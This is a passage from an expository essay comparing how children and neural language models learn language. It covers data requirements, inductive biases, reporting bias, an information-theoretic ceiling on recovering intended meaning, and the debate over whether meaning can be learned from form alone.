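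The transformers failed most clearly on questions, where they did no better with 100 million words of training text than with 10 million. The original GPT-2 performed about as well as five-year-olds, who have heard at most about 60 million words, so the gap in words for this rule is roughly a hundredfold. This is a loose estimate, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out, and GPT-2 learned from a different kind of text. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on child-sized corpora neither refute the argument for inborn constraints nor show that such constraints are necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine constructions, so a network can learn the rules with enough training.

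### Supplying a missing bias

If networks need more data because they start with the wrong inductive biases, giving them better ones should reduce the amount they need. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

One way to reduce the amount of text a network needs is to train it first on a formal language, an artificial set of strings defined by exact rules. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, got the best results from strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close but pairs may cross, as in "([)]". To predict the next bracket, a network has to track which ones are still open, much as it must keep track of a subject until the verb arrives. A model with a billion weights that began this way matched one trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text while using a third fewer tokens, and it did better on grammar. Smaller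 models got worse at predicting text if the bracket phase lasted too long. Training first on repetitive strings didn't help with prediction, and random strings did harm.

A first phase of training can help even if its data doesn't resemble language. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained networks first on piano music, artificial grammars or patterns generated by simple rules, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best networks needed about 60% of the usual tokens to predict text equally well. But their scores on language tests changed by only about a percentage point, and starting with English Wikipedia worked far better. Starting with random numbers also helped slightly, so part of the gain may not come from structure.

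Yang and colleagues tried the bracket method on their 10-million-word corpus, along with two other biases. In one version, they steered each word's attention towards words close to it in the sentence's grammatical structure. This gave the best scores on BLiMP and similar tests and helped somewhat with questions and "himself", but not with moving question words. The network also had outside help, because the structures came from a parser, a program trained on sentences that people had analysed by hand.

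The other version imitated a young child's limited memory by penalising attention to distant words and relaxing the penalty as training went on. A penalty of 0.6 per word of distance cuts the weight of a word ten places back, relative to the current word, to about 1/400 of what it would otherwise be. By the tenth pass, the penalty has shrunk to about 0.006 and cuts that weight by only 6%. This version also improved scores on the general tests, but it helped with moving question words only when combined with the brackets. None of the biases consistently improved results on all four rules. Every network in this experiment trained on the same 10 million words, so the results don't show how much data any of the biases would save.

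The most ambitious method tries to give a network an entire prior. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, started from a Bayesian model that favours languages with short descriptions. They then repeated the following steps 25,000 times:

1. Draw a formal language at random from the Bayesian model's prior.
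2. Train a copy of the network on some strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from it.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn the language better.

The resulting network learned 56 new formal languages almost as efficiently as a Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples. McCoy and Griffiths then trained their network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, far too much for the Bayesian learner to process. Their network outperformed an ordinary one on recursion, in which one phrase contains another of the same kind, and on priming, in which a recently used structure becomes more likely. But the tenfold reduction in examples applies only to the formal languages.

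*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network acquired a good starting point rather than a prior. A prior keeps influencing a learner throughout training, but McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it increasingly memorised its examples and, on many of the languages, got worse at predicting new strings. They also tested it on a language in which some number of A's must be followed by the same number of B's. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 A's, the network correctly predicted where a string should end only for up to 38 A's. The Bayesian learner had found the rule and could handle any number. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian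 Priors*, likewise found that this kind of training does not instil a preference for simplicity.

Failing at 39 A's is a minor flaw in a model of people, because people would also lose track. The memorising is more serious, because a child doesn't get worse at English by hearing more of it. Still, a good starting point did reduce the amount of data needed, which is the practical question here.

All these reductions are small compared with the gap. Needing a third less text is a reduction by a factor of 1.5. Closing a million-fold gap would take about 34 independent reductions of that size, and closing a hundred-fold gap would take about 11.

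### Separating the causes

Besides inherited biases, the gap could come from the kind of text, from perception or from interaction with other people. The kind of text is the easiest to test, because researchers can train identical networks on equal amounts of two kinds. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that speech directed at children helped models judge grammar, while Wikipedia helped with tasks about meaning.

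Yang and colleagues report an overall advantage for their child-style text, including on questions. But in their results, transformers trained on Wikipedia scored higher on questions at every corpus size. Apart from "wanna", which hardly occurs in Wikipedia, the differences were mostly under ten percentage points, so the choice of words and sentences explains little of the gap. These experiments can't test the effects of intonation or timing, because transcripts leave them out.

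The effect of perception is harder to isolate. Blind children learn to talk, so sight can't be essential, but they still hear voices, handle objects and share situations with other people. BabyLM had a category for models that learn from captioned pictures as well as text. It received one entry in 2025, which did worse than the organisers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back, so this result is very weak evidence about how much seeing helps a child learn language.

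In the category for interaction, a small model wrote text and a larger one corrected or rated it. The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, while the best GPT-BERT model, trained on text alone, averaged 63.0. Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because the larger model had learned from a vast corpus and could pass on some of that knowledge in its feedback. Feedback may matter more for learning what people mean than for learning grammar. As evidence from children, Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian lowlands, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. The organisers dropped both categories for 2026, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

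Experiments that add a bias to a network can show that the bias helps it learn, but not that children have the same bias or how they acquired it. Children might learn language quickly because brains and languages adapted to each other, or because human brains learn everything quickly. To tell these apart, researchers could compare people and networks on material that no earlier human learners have shaped, such as sequences from a randomly generated process. If people needed far less data there too, most of their advantage would be general. The fit between languages and people would be the more likely explanation if the advantage appeared only with human languages. The experiments with altered languages mainly provide the data on networks for this comparison. Even the full comparison would not isolate what is inborn, because adult volunteers would bring years of other learning to the task.

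### What the gap can measure

The millionfold figure far overestimates how much co-adaptation helps human learners. It includes the text a leading model uses to learn things other than language, and co-adaptation may be only one of several causes of the gap. On common grammar, a network trained on 100 million words comes within a few points of individual human performance. For questions, the gap in text is closer to a hundredfold, and perception, interaction and general learning ability may account for some of it.

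The benefit people get from co-adaptation could be larger than even this smaller gap. Languages that became regular as people passed them on are easier for networks too, and the gap leaves out any benefit that both learners share. Networks also have advantages that make the gap smaller, such as a large and exact memory, up to ten passes through the same text, and designs that developers chose partly because they worked well on language. The gap is therefore an upper limit only on the benefit that people get from co-adaptation and networks do not, and only after researchers allow for those advantages. To measure the shared benefit, researchers would have to compare how quickly the same network learns languages with and without a history of human learners.

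## What speakers leave for a human listener to supply

More text helps a learner only if it contains what the learner lacks, and people leave out much of what they expect others to infer. A cook who is making soup and has a large pot, a small pot, a large pan and a small pan can ask an assistant for "the large one", and the assistant can infer from the soup that the cook means the pot. Someone who reads only those words can't tell whether the cook wanted a pot or a pan.

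The shorter request is also more efficient. If the cook is equally likely to want any of the four, the assistant starts with log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of uncertainty. Knowing that they are making soup rules out the pans and leaves 1 bit, so the word "pot" would add no information. "The large one" resolves the remaining bit.

### Why an efficient language looks ambiguous

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2012), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, prove that any efficient communication system is ambiguous out of context, as long as context carries some information about meaning. They write H(M) for the entropy of the meaning, which is the average number of bits a listener needs to identify it, and H(M | C) for the average number still needed once the listener knows the context. H(M | C) is smaller than H(M) when context is informative, and an efficient language conveys only the smaller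 amount. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that nobody can reliably resolve H(M) bits of uncertainty with fewer than H(M) bits of information, so some messages must look ambiguous to anyone who sees them without their context. The proof assumes very little about the meanings or contexts, but it does require speakers and listeners to have similar expectations about language and the world, and to be equally good at using context.

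A second argument is that ambiguity saves effort. Short, common words are easier to say and understand than long, rare ones, so it helps to use one of them for two meanings that rarely come up in the same situation. English uses "run" for both a score in baseball and a tear in a pair of tights, and people rarely confuse the two. Pilots do the opposite when they say "Bravo" instead of "B", using an extra syllable to be clear on a noisy radio.

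This second argument predicts that easier words have more meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested it on large word lists for English, German and Dutch. In all three languages, shorter and more frequent word forms had more homophones, and length and frequency each had a separate effect. Shorter and more frequent English words also had more related senses. The results for syllables were mixed. In German, longer syllables appeared in more words, the reverse of the prediction. Because the three languages are closely related, the pattern may not hold in all languages.

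Chomsky cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication, but Piantadosi and colleagues think it is a sign of the opposite. Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, replies that they missed Chomsky's point, which was about the biological capacity for structured symbolic computation. Svenonius may be right, but this doesn't affect the explanation of why people leave things out, which depends only on how they use the words they have.

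The explanation also requires that filling the gaps takes listeners little effort. As Levinson puts it, "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". Speakers seem to rely on listeners making these inferences easily. In an experiment by Victor Ferreira and colleagues, people often said "small bat" when a larger bat was also in view, but they were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other bat was the animal.

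### Dropped pronouns

Speakers also leave out whole words. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) summarises evidence that they do this more often when context makes a word predictable. A Mandarin speaker can ask "Have chewing gum?" and mean "Do you have chewing gum?" Linguists call the missing word a zero pronoun. Spanish speakers drop pronouns too, but the ending of a Spanish verb usually shows who the subject is. Mandarin verbs have no such endings, so the listener has to rely on context.

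According to *A Survey on Zero Pronoun Translation* (2023), Chinese speakers drop about 26% of pronouns in dialogue, while Chinese newswire writers drop 7%. This gap would make sense if writers include more pronouns because their readers don't share their situation, although news reports and conversations also differ in subject matter.

Readers can often work out a missing pronoun from the surrounding text. If a character has been chopping and frying for a paragraph, for example, readers can tell who stirs the pot even if the sentence leaves out the subject. Zhang, Li and Hale (2022), in *Quantifying Discourse Support for Omitted Pronouns*, measured how well each verb in a Chinese story fitted what a character had been doing up to that point. The fit was closer where the writer had omitted the subject than where the writer had expressed it.

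### Black sheep and other things worth mentioning

People also leave out facts that everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the mismatch to speakers trying to be informative, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a basic rule of conversation, and preferring to talk about what interests people.

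The standard example is the colour of sheep. In the blog post *Language bias and black sheep* (2016), Hal Daumé reports that "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English text, 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French. In Korean, "white sheep" is more common, by 1.5 to 1. The English figure exaggerates the bias because it includes film titles and the idiom for a family's disgrace. Still, a program that estimated the colours of real sheep from the English counts would calculate that nearly all sheep are black.

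Readers of the post pointed out that the truth is not hard to find. One searched the web for "most sheep are white" and got 64 results. "Most sheep are black" got two, and neither page claimed it. Another reader, Adam Kalai, checked word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words found near it. In vectors trained on Google News, "sheep" was closer to "white" than to "black".

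Gordon and Van Durme show that unstated facts leave traces of this kind in many sentences. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have branches, since otherwise nobody would bother to write it.

The first language models that researchers tested made limited use of such traces. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models gave better estimates than raw word counts for common but unspoken events, but overestimated very rare ones. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often 521 familiar objects have each of 11 colours. Writers name a colour in about 20% of mentions of things like cars, which can be any colour, but in fewer than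 6% of mentions of things like carrots, which have one typical colour. The colour they do name is often the unusual one. Google's collection of books mentions green bananas more than four times as often as yellow ones. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour word that most often precedes the object's name gives the right answer 43.9% of the time, while the best language model was right 42.9% of the time.

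Within a year, larger models gave a different result. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave models five worked examples and then asked about the colours of the same objects. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered correctly about 20% of the time and the largest 82.3%. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, scored 80.8%. The answers of both large models also agreed more closely with people's judgements than with the word counts. Liu and colleagues note that the large models may have memorised longer passages that state the colours outright, but the models would still have learned the colours from text.

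The newest study, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), found that scale alone does not always help models trained on captioned pictures. People might caption a picture "a cat and a dog" but seldom mention which animal is on the left. In a collection of some two billion captions, only about 0.1% described where things were relative to each other, and about 0.1% mentioned what was absent. CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions, scored 26% to 31% on a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%, and training them on more pictures did not help.

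The missing details were not hard to put into words. When Kamath and colleagues asked people for them, 52 of 100 captions mentioned what was absent, compared with 2 under ordinary instructions, and 44 mentioned what came before or after the scene, also up from 2. Commercial models from 2024 had already overcome much of the problem. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations, though only 64.7% on negation. The models' developers have not published the training data, so we can't tell how they did it.

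These results are compatible with those about colour. A model that learns from captions needs the phrase "to the left of" to appear with a picture that shows that relation, whereas a model that learns from text can learn the colour of bananas from any sentence that implies it.

### A ceiling on recovering what someone meant

Reporting bias concerns general facts. Cheng and Cotterell ask instead how often anyone could use the words alone to recover what a speaker meant on a particular occasion. Their model of communication has three main variables.

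- M is the meaning that the speaker intends.
- C is the context, which covers everything except the current utterance, including the physical situation and the earlier conversation.
- U is the utterance, meaning the words that the speaker chooses to convey M in that context.

A listener who has both U and C can usually work out M. A reader who has only U faces an uncertainty of H(M | U). The amount by which learning the context would reduce this uncertainty is called the conditional mutual information:

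I(M; C | U) = H(M | U) − H(M | U, C).

Rearranging gives the equation at the centre of their argument:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who was there, which is close to zero when people understand each other. The second is the information that only the context can supply. For "the large one", the first term is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit.

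Cheng and Cotterell turn this uncertainty into a limit on success with Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose a reader guesses the meaning and is right with probability p. Now count the bits that someone would need to tell the reader the true meaning. Saying whether the guess was right takes on average at most

H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If the guess was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, the reader also needs to know which of the other meanings is correct. With |M| possible meanings, that takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. Together these must cover the reader's uncertainty:

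H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(|M| − 1).

Solving for the p outside H₂ gives the first theorem:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1).

Because p appears on both sides, a computer has to find the largest value that satisfies the inequality. The limit applies to every language model, regardless of its size or how much text it has learned from, because a model that receives only U computes its internal representation from U, and no computation can add information about M that U lacks.

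The kitchen example has four meanings and 1 bit of remaining uncertainty. At p = 0.81, H₂(p) is about 0.70 and the other term, 0.19 × log₂ 3, is about 0.30. They add up to about 1 bit, so the ceiling is about 0.81. But the large pot and the large pan are equally likely, so the reader's best guess is right only half the time.

The ceiling is so much higher because Fano's inequality depends only on the amount of uncertainty and the number of meanings. A reader would also have 1 bit of uncertainty if one meaning had a probability of 0.81 and the other three shared the rest equally. That reader could succeed 81% of the time. Actual performance in other cases can fall far below the ceiling.

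A second theorem covers continuous meanings such as shades of colour, where a guess counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance ε of the true meaning. Cheng and Cotterell choose as many reference points as they can fit at least 2ε apart, assign every meaning to its nearest point, and apply Fano's inequality to identifying that point. Their proof assumes that a correct guess always has the same nearest point as the true meaning, which can fail near the border between two points. Take a scale from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.25, and reference points at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the meaning is equally likely to be 0.24 or 0.26 and the utterance gives no information about which, a guess of 0.25 is always correct. But the two meanings have different nearest points, so the theorem would limit success to about 77%. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, for example that all meanings lie exactly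 at the reference points. The first theorem doesn't have this problem.

### The limit in practice

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorems on artificial languages. In one set, each language had ten meanings, ten contexts and 15 signals. Ten of the signals each had a fixed meaning, and the other five were useless without the context. The languages differed in how often speakers used those ten. Networks that saw only the signals did better as the signals carried more information, and they never passed the ceiling.

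For a test on real language, they took 904,996 utterances from Chinese television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. They used six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three trained only on text and three on images as well. They ran each model on the utterances and trained a small network to identify the pronoun from the model's internal activity.

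A simple baseline that reads the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. None of the models did much better, and all stayed below the ceiling of about 93%. These percentages look high mainly because four out of five utterances include the pronoun. When the pronoun was dropped, the baseline was right only about a quarter of the time, and the ceiling was about two thirds.

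However, the ceiling could be slightly higher than 93% for a reader of the whole subtitle. Cheng and Cotterell calculated it from only 13 forms of utterance, the 12 pronouns and "dropped", and ignored the other words, which could help narrow down the missing pronoun. The models received those words and still gained little over the baseline, which suggests that a short line of dialogue contains few clues that models of this size can use.

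The other test used 38,975 rounds of a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a chip, for example as "darkish red", and the other has to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept only rounds in which the listener succeeded. The models received the description without the chips and had to estimate the colour as a point in a three-dimensional space whose axes run from 0 to 1. At a tolerance of 0.2, the ceiling was 70%, and every model scored below it.

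The models had a much harder task than the listeners. "Purple" covers many shades, but a listener only has to choose the most purple of three chips. The 70% figure is also less secure than the one for pronouns, because it depends on the second theorem. Cheng and Cotterell had to estimate the remaining uncertainty from a classifier's errors. An imperfect classifier inflates that estimate, which makes the ceiling too low.

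### What the surrounding text restores

The first theorem applies to people as well as machines. A Mandarin speaker who reads one subtitle, without the picture or the previous lines, faces the same limit as a language model. The models trained on images had no advantage in this respect, since they didn't see the programme either. Bender and Koller's thought experiment and a 2021 proof by William Merrill and colleagues concern whether a system can learn meaning from form, but Cheng and Cotterell's theorem would apply even to a reader who had learned the language perfectly.

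It is also a theorem about single utterances, whereas a language model usually reads them as part of a longer text. Their context includes the earlier conversation, so we can divide C into the surrounding text, T, and everything else, S. The contribution of context then splits in two:

I(M; C | U) = I(M; T | U) + I(M; S | U, T).

A reader of the whole document lacks only the second part. Suppose the cook's request appears in a story, and the rest of the page lets a reader choose correctly between pot and pan 90% of the time instead of 50%. The remaining uncertainty then falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, and the ceiling rises from 0.81 to about 0.93.

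How much of a situation a text describes depends on whom the words were meant for. A novelist has to tell readers who is in the kitchen and what is on the stove, since they have no other way to find out. Actors in a television drama can point at the stove, and the subtitles don't record the gesture. Subtitles are therefore close to a worst case for a reader who has only text, and most published writing should be easier to understand.

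### With billions of other documents

A language model has also learned from a vast number of other documents, which help most with general knowledge. One writer doesn't mention that sheep are white, but another does, or writes something that makes sense only if they are. It doesn't matter which document a model learns such a fact from.

Other documents help much less with the details of a particular occasion. If a diner writes to a friend that the soup was cold, and nobody recorded its temperature, other texts can show only what people usually mean by cold soup. But a stranger who reads the letter can't tell exactly how cold it was either, so this limit applies to people as well as models.

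People have a clearer advantage with general knowledge that hardly anyone writes down. Gordon and Van Durme think some of what readers need is never stated, because people are born with it or learn it before they can talk. One of their examples is that an object can't be in two places at once. "Never" is too strong, since their paper states this and alibis in detective stories depend on it. A better example might be how hard to press a pear to tell if it's ripe. A recipe may say a ripe pear yields to gentle pressure, and anyone who has handled fruit knows how gentle that is.

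Writers leave things out according to what they expect readers to assume, so a reader with different assumptions will fill the gaps wrongly. Piantadosi and colleagues' proof doesn't cover such a reader, because it requires shared expectations. Suppose a writer mentions a sheep without giving its colour, because readers will be 95% sure that it is white. Under the measure used to train language models, a reader with that expectation gets a penalty of only 0.07 bits if the sheep is white. A reader who took the 25 to 1 ratio at face value would give white a probability of 1 in 26 and get a penalty of 4.7 bits. More text can correct this kind of error, as the results on colour show, but it can't recover details that nobody recorded.

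People who notice that they lack context can ask "Which one?" Cheng and Cotterell's model covers a single message in one direction, so it leaves out such exchanges. A network can't question the people who wrote its training text, but once it is in use, it can ask a cook whether they want the pot or the pan.

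## Whether meaning can be learned from form alone

A reader who knows a language perfectly may still lack the context to tell what someone meant. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a stronger claim about systems that begin without knowing the language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning at all, however much text it gets. Their argument has four steps:

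1. Meaning is a relation between the forms of a language and something outside language.
2. A language model, in the strict sense of a system trained only to predict strings, receives nothing but forms.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. A language model therefore can't learn meaning, and a sensitive enough test will expose this.

Bender and Koller describe two such relations, one between expressions and intended meanings, and one between expressions and standing meanings, which stay the same on every occasion of use. "The soup is cold" has the same standing meaning whether a diner is complaining or a cook is announcing lunch. Standing meanings also have to connect with the world, since people can check whether a sentence is true. Step 2 is true by definition, and step 1 fits reference and intended meaning well. Most of the dispute is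 about step 3.

### The octopus and the Java programs

In the first thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

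The second thought experiment avoids the complications of human intentions. The meaning of a Java program is the output it produces for each input. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code shared on GitHub, but never gets a compiler or any sample outputs. Bender and Koller argue that it could not run a program, because the form of the code does not contain information on how to execute it.

Bender and Koller also tried some prompts on GPT-2. Its five continuations of "Three plus five equals" included seven, six, ten and five, but never eight. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and probably beyond any model trained purely on text. This prediction failed within months. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of their prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, with some extra prompting, gave reasonable advice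 about bears. GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, so it was the kind of model the prediction covered. Models in 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and write working software, although text prediction is now only part of their training.

The failed prediction does not refute the argument. As Michael points out, step 4 is only the claim that some test exists which the system would fail, and no number of passed tests can disprove that. Success at translation might not refute the argument either. Bender and Koller granted that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

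One part of the argument does not depend on what models can write. An octopus that has encountered the word "coconut" only in messages can't pick out a coconut from a row of fruit, because it has no experience that connects the word with the object. Getting better at conversation would not give it that experience.

B, by contrast, has a human body and a human upbringing. Bender and Koller cite studies of children which suggest that the octopus lacks more than human biases. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. These children had human brains, and the languages had been shaped by learners like them, yet they evidently needed other people as well as exposure. However, they had only a child's amount of data, so the studies can't rule out that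 trillions of words would make up for the absence of other people.

### What a learner could get from true statements

Critics of the Java example pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which programmers state what a piece of code should produce. The condition in a line such as "assert x == 3" will nearly always be true when the program runs. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn from such tests, but only if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding. Michael replies that a model trained to predict text doesn't need to be equipped in this way. The value of f(x) usually comes after the text "assertEquals(f(x), ", so a model has to learn what f does to predict it well.

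Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much an ideal learner could learn from such statements. They imagine an assertion oracle, which tells the learner whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner may ask as many questions as it likes, but it must eventually stop and store a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, must then tell from two stored representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context where both can occur. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language's meaning.

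In a language of sums, a learner can find out which expressions are equal by asking yes-or-no questions. To process "2+6", it goes through a fixed list of expressions that begins 0, 1, 2 and asks whether each has the same value as "2+6". The first yes comes at 8, the ninth expression in the list, so the learner stores 9. It likewise stores 9 for "4+4" and 10 for "2+7", and two sums are equal if their stored numbers match. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself. The results hold in every context because "2+6" has the same value inside "2+6+4" as it has alone. The method works for every language in which expressions keep their value in all contexts, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency.

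Human languages are not strongly transparent, because words such as "it" and "here" refer to different things in different contexts. Merrill and colleagues built a family of simple programming languages in which this kind of dependence prevents the learner from emulating the language. Each language has a hidden number m, which may be any whole number or infinity. A program supplies a number n and prints whether n is less than m. To emulate the language, the learner must know for every n whether the expression "n is less than m" has the same value as "True".

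Suppose the learner asks about 10, 100 and 1,000 and gets a yes each time. An infinite m would explain these answers, and so would an m of 1,001. The two languages differ when n is 1,001, where the expression is true if m is infinite and false if m is 1,001. A yes for 1,001 would rule out that m, but a larger finite m would still fit. If m is infinite, the learner must stop asking at some point, and wherever it stops, some finite m would have produced the same answers.

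This proof is structured like Gold's proof about grammars and has similar limits. The learner fails only because m might be infinite. If it knew that m was finite, it could try each number in turn until the answer was no. If it knew that m was between one and a million, it could find m in 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues also allow no errors. A learner that got a yes at one million and assumed that m was infinite would be wrong only about programs with larger numbers, which might hardly ever come up.

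Merrill and colleagues compare m to a cryptographic key, because it lets whoever has it interpret a language that others may never work out. Co-adaptation could have given people such a key. If people are born with expectations that settle how to interpret a language, they never need to put those expectations into words, and an outsider might not be able to recover them from text. But any part of the key that children have to learn from the language itself must survive the transmission bottleneck, so a network could learn it too. An outsider therefore risks missing only what people do not get from language, which is inborn expectations and shared experience. Since inborn biases specific to grammar seem to be weak, shared experience is probably the larger gap.

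Merrill and colleagues expect the added complexity of human languages to make meaning harder to learn, but they do not claim to have proved anything about those languages. Ordinary text is also a worse source than the oracle because a learner can't choose its questions, some writers are mistaken or lying, and few people assert the obvious (reporting bias).

### A test with trained networks

A real network may fail to learn where an ideal learner succeeds. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested this with an artificial language of logic, whose sentences combine T (true) and F (false) using "and", "or" and "not". They trained networks on 819.2 million lines, each stating that two sentences have the same truth value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". T and F never appeared as whole sentences, so no line directly stated whether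 a sentence was true.

One network was a GPT-2-type model, which predicts the next symbol, and the other was a RoBERTa-type model, which fills in blanks. The researchers ran two tests on new sentences, and guessing would score 50% on either. First, they trained a simple classifier to judge from a network's internal activity whether two sentences had the same truth value. Second, they checked whether the network itself gave the right truth value a higher probability than the wrong one. They then repeated the experiment with a language that had the same grammar but context-dependent meanings, where "not T" in one part of a sentence could turn a T elsewhere into F.

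| Network | Test | Fixed meanings | Context-dependent meanings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 type | Comparing two sentences | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2 type | Evaluating one sentence | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa type | Comparing two sentences | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa type | Evaluating one sentence | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Meaning was harder to learn when it depended on context, but it could still be learned, at least by the network that predicted the next symbol. Wu and colleagues present the results for fixed meanings as an answer to Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic, because in that case the networks learned to evaluate expressions from strings alone.

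The results depended heavily on which strings the network was trained on. When the training lines left out trivial statements that a sentence equals itself, the score on the comparison test fell to about 50%. With those statements it reached 92.7%, and adding each equation in reverse raised it to 98.8%. The network apparently needed the trivial statements to learn what "=" means. People rarely write that a thing is itself, so ordinary text may not make such meanings as clear.

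Bender and Koller could object that the training data was not pure form, because a program with access to the truth values had selected every line. That is true, but people also choose what to write according to what they mean. So although a model receives only form, meaning helped determine which forms it receives, which weakens step 3. That step requires that the traces of meaning in text be insufficient for learning meaning, which must be established case by case.

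Wu and colleagues also tried English. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" can differ in truth if she doesn't know that they are the same man, whereas "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" can't. A classifier that used the internal activity of the largest GPT-2 could not tell the two kinds of pair apart once every sentence contained both a verb like "wants" and a verb like "speaks". It scored 50.4%, mostly because it judged nearly all the pairs equivalent, and one that used BERT, an early Google model, scored 51.0%. This is weak evidence about what can be learned from text, because both models date from before 2020, a classifier can miss information that a network has, and, as the researchers add, people without training would probably call such pairs equivalent too.

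### How much grounding is enough

The learner that stored a 9 for "2+6" knew which sums were equal, but nothing connected its 9 with eight objects. It had recovered the language's structure without knowing what that structure was about. Michael argues that this is common in statistics. A hidden Markov model, for example, explains a series of observations by a sequence of unobserved states. A program can sometimes work out the states and how they follow one another, so that someone has to supply only their names.

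Michael applies this to the octopus. Suppose it has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but does not know what any of the colours look like. It follows the cable ashore, and A shows it an example of each extreme. It can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

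The octopus might be missing very little information, by a rough count. With 1,000 colour words and no idea of how they relate, there are 1,000! ways to match words to colours, and picking the right one takes about 8,530 bits. If the octopus already has the words in their correct places on the three scales, it needs to know only which scale is which and which end of each is which. That leaves 6 × 8, or 48, possibilities, and picking the right one takes about 5.6 bits. Real words would not fit this scheme exactly, but the saving could still be enormous.

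Bender accepted during a discussion of the paper that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle get a learner a long way toward meaning. If so, the argument she made with Koller shows that some grounding is necessary, but not how much. This is much weaker than the claim that nothing about meaning can be learned from form.

Michael's argument also depends on certain conditions. The program in the statistical example started with a specification of what kind of model to look for, which he calls a very strong assumption. Patterns in text may also reflect writers' habits instead of the world. If programmers tend to test their code on certain kinds of input, a model may not be able to distinguish this habit from the rules of Java.

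The labels also have to fit what the learner perceives. Most octopuses have only one kind of light receptor and probably can't see colour as people do, so being on the beach might not help a real one learn colour words. These words match distinctions that human eyes make, so three demonstrations are enough only for a learner whose senses make similar distinctions. Co-adaptation thus helps an outsider with the first stage, because generations of learners have left regular structure in the language. It may hinder the second, because that structure matches human perception. Cameras are designed to record colours for human eyes, so a model that receives photographs is better placed than an octopus to learn colour words.

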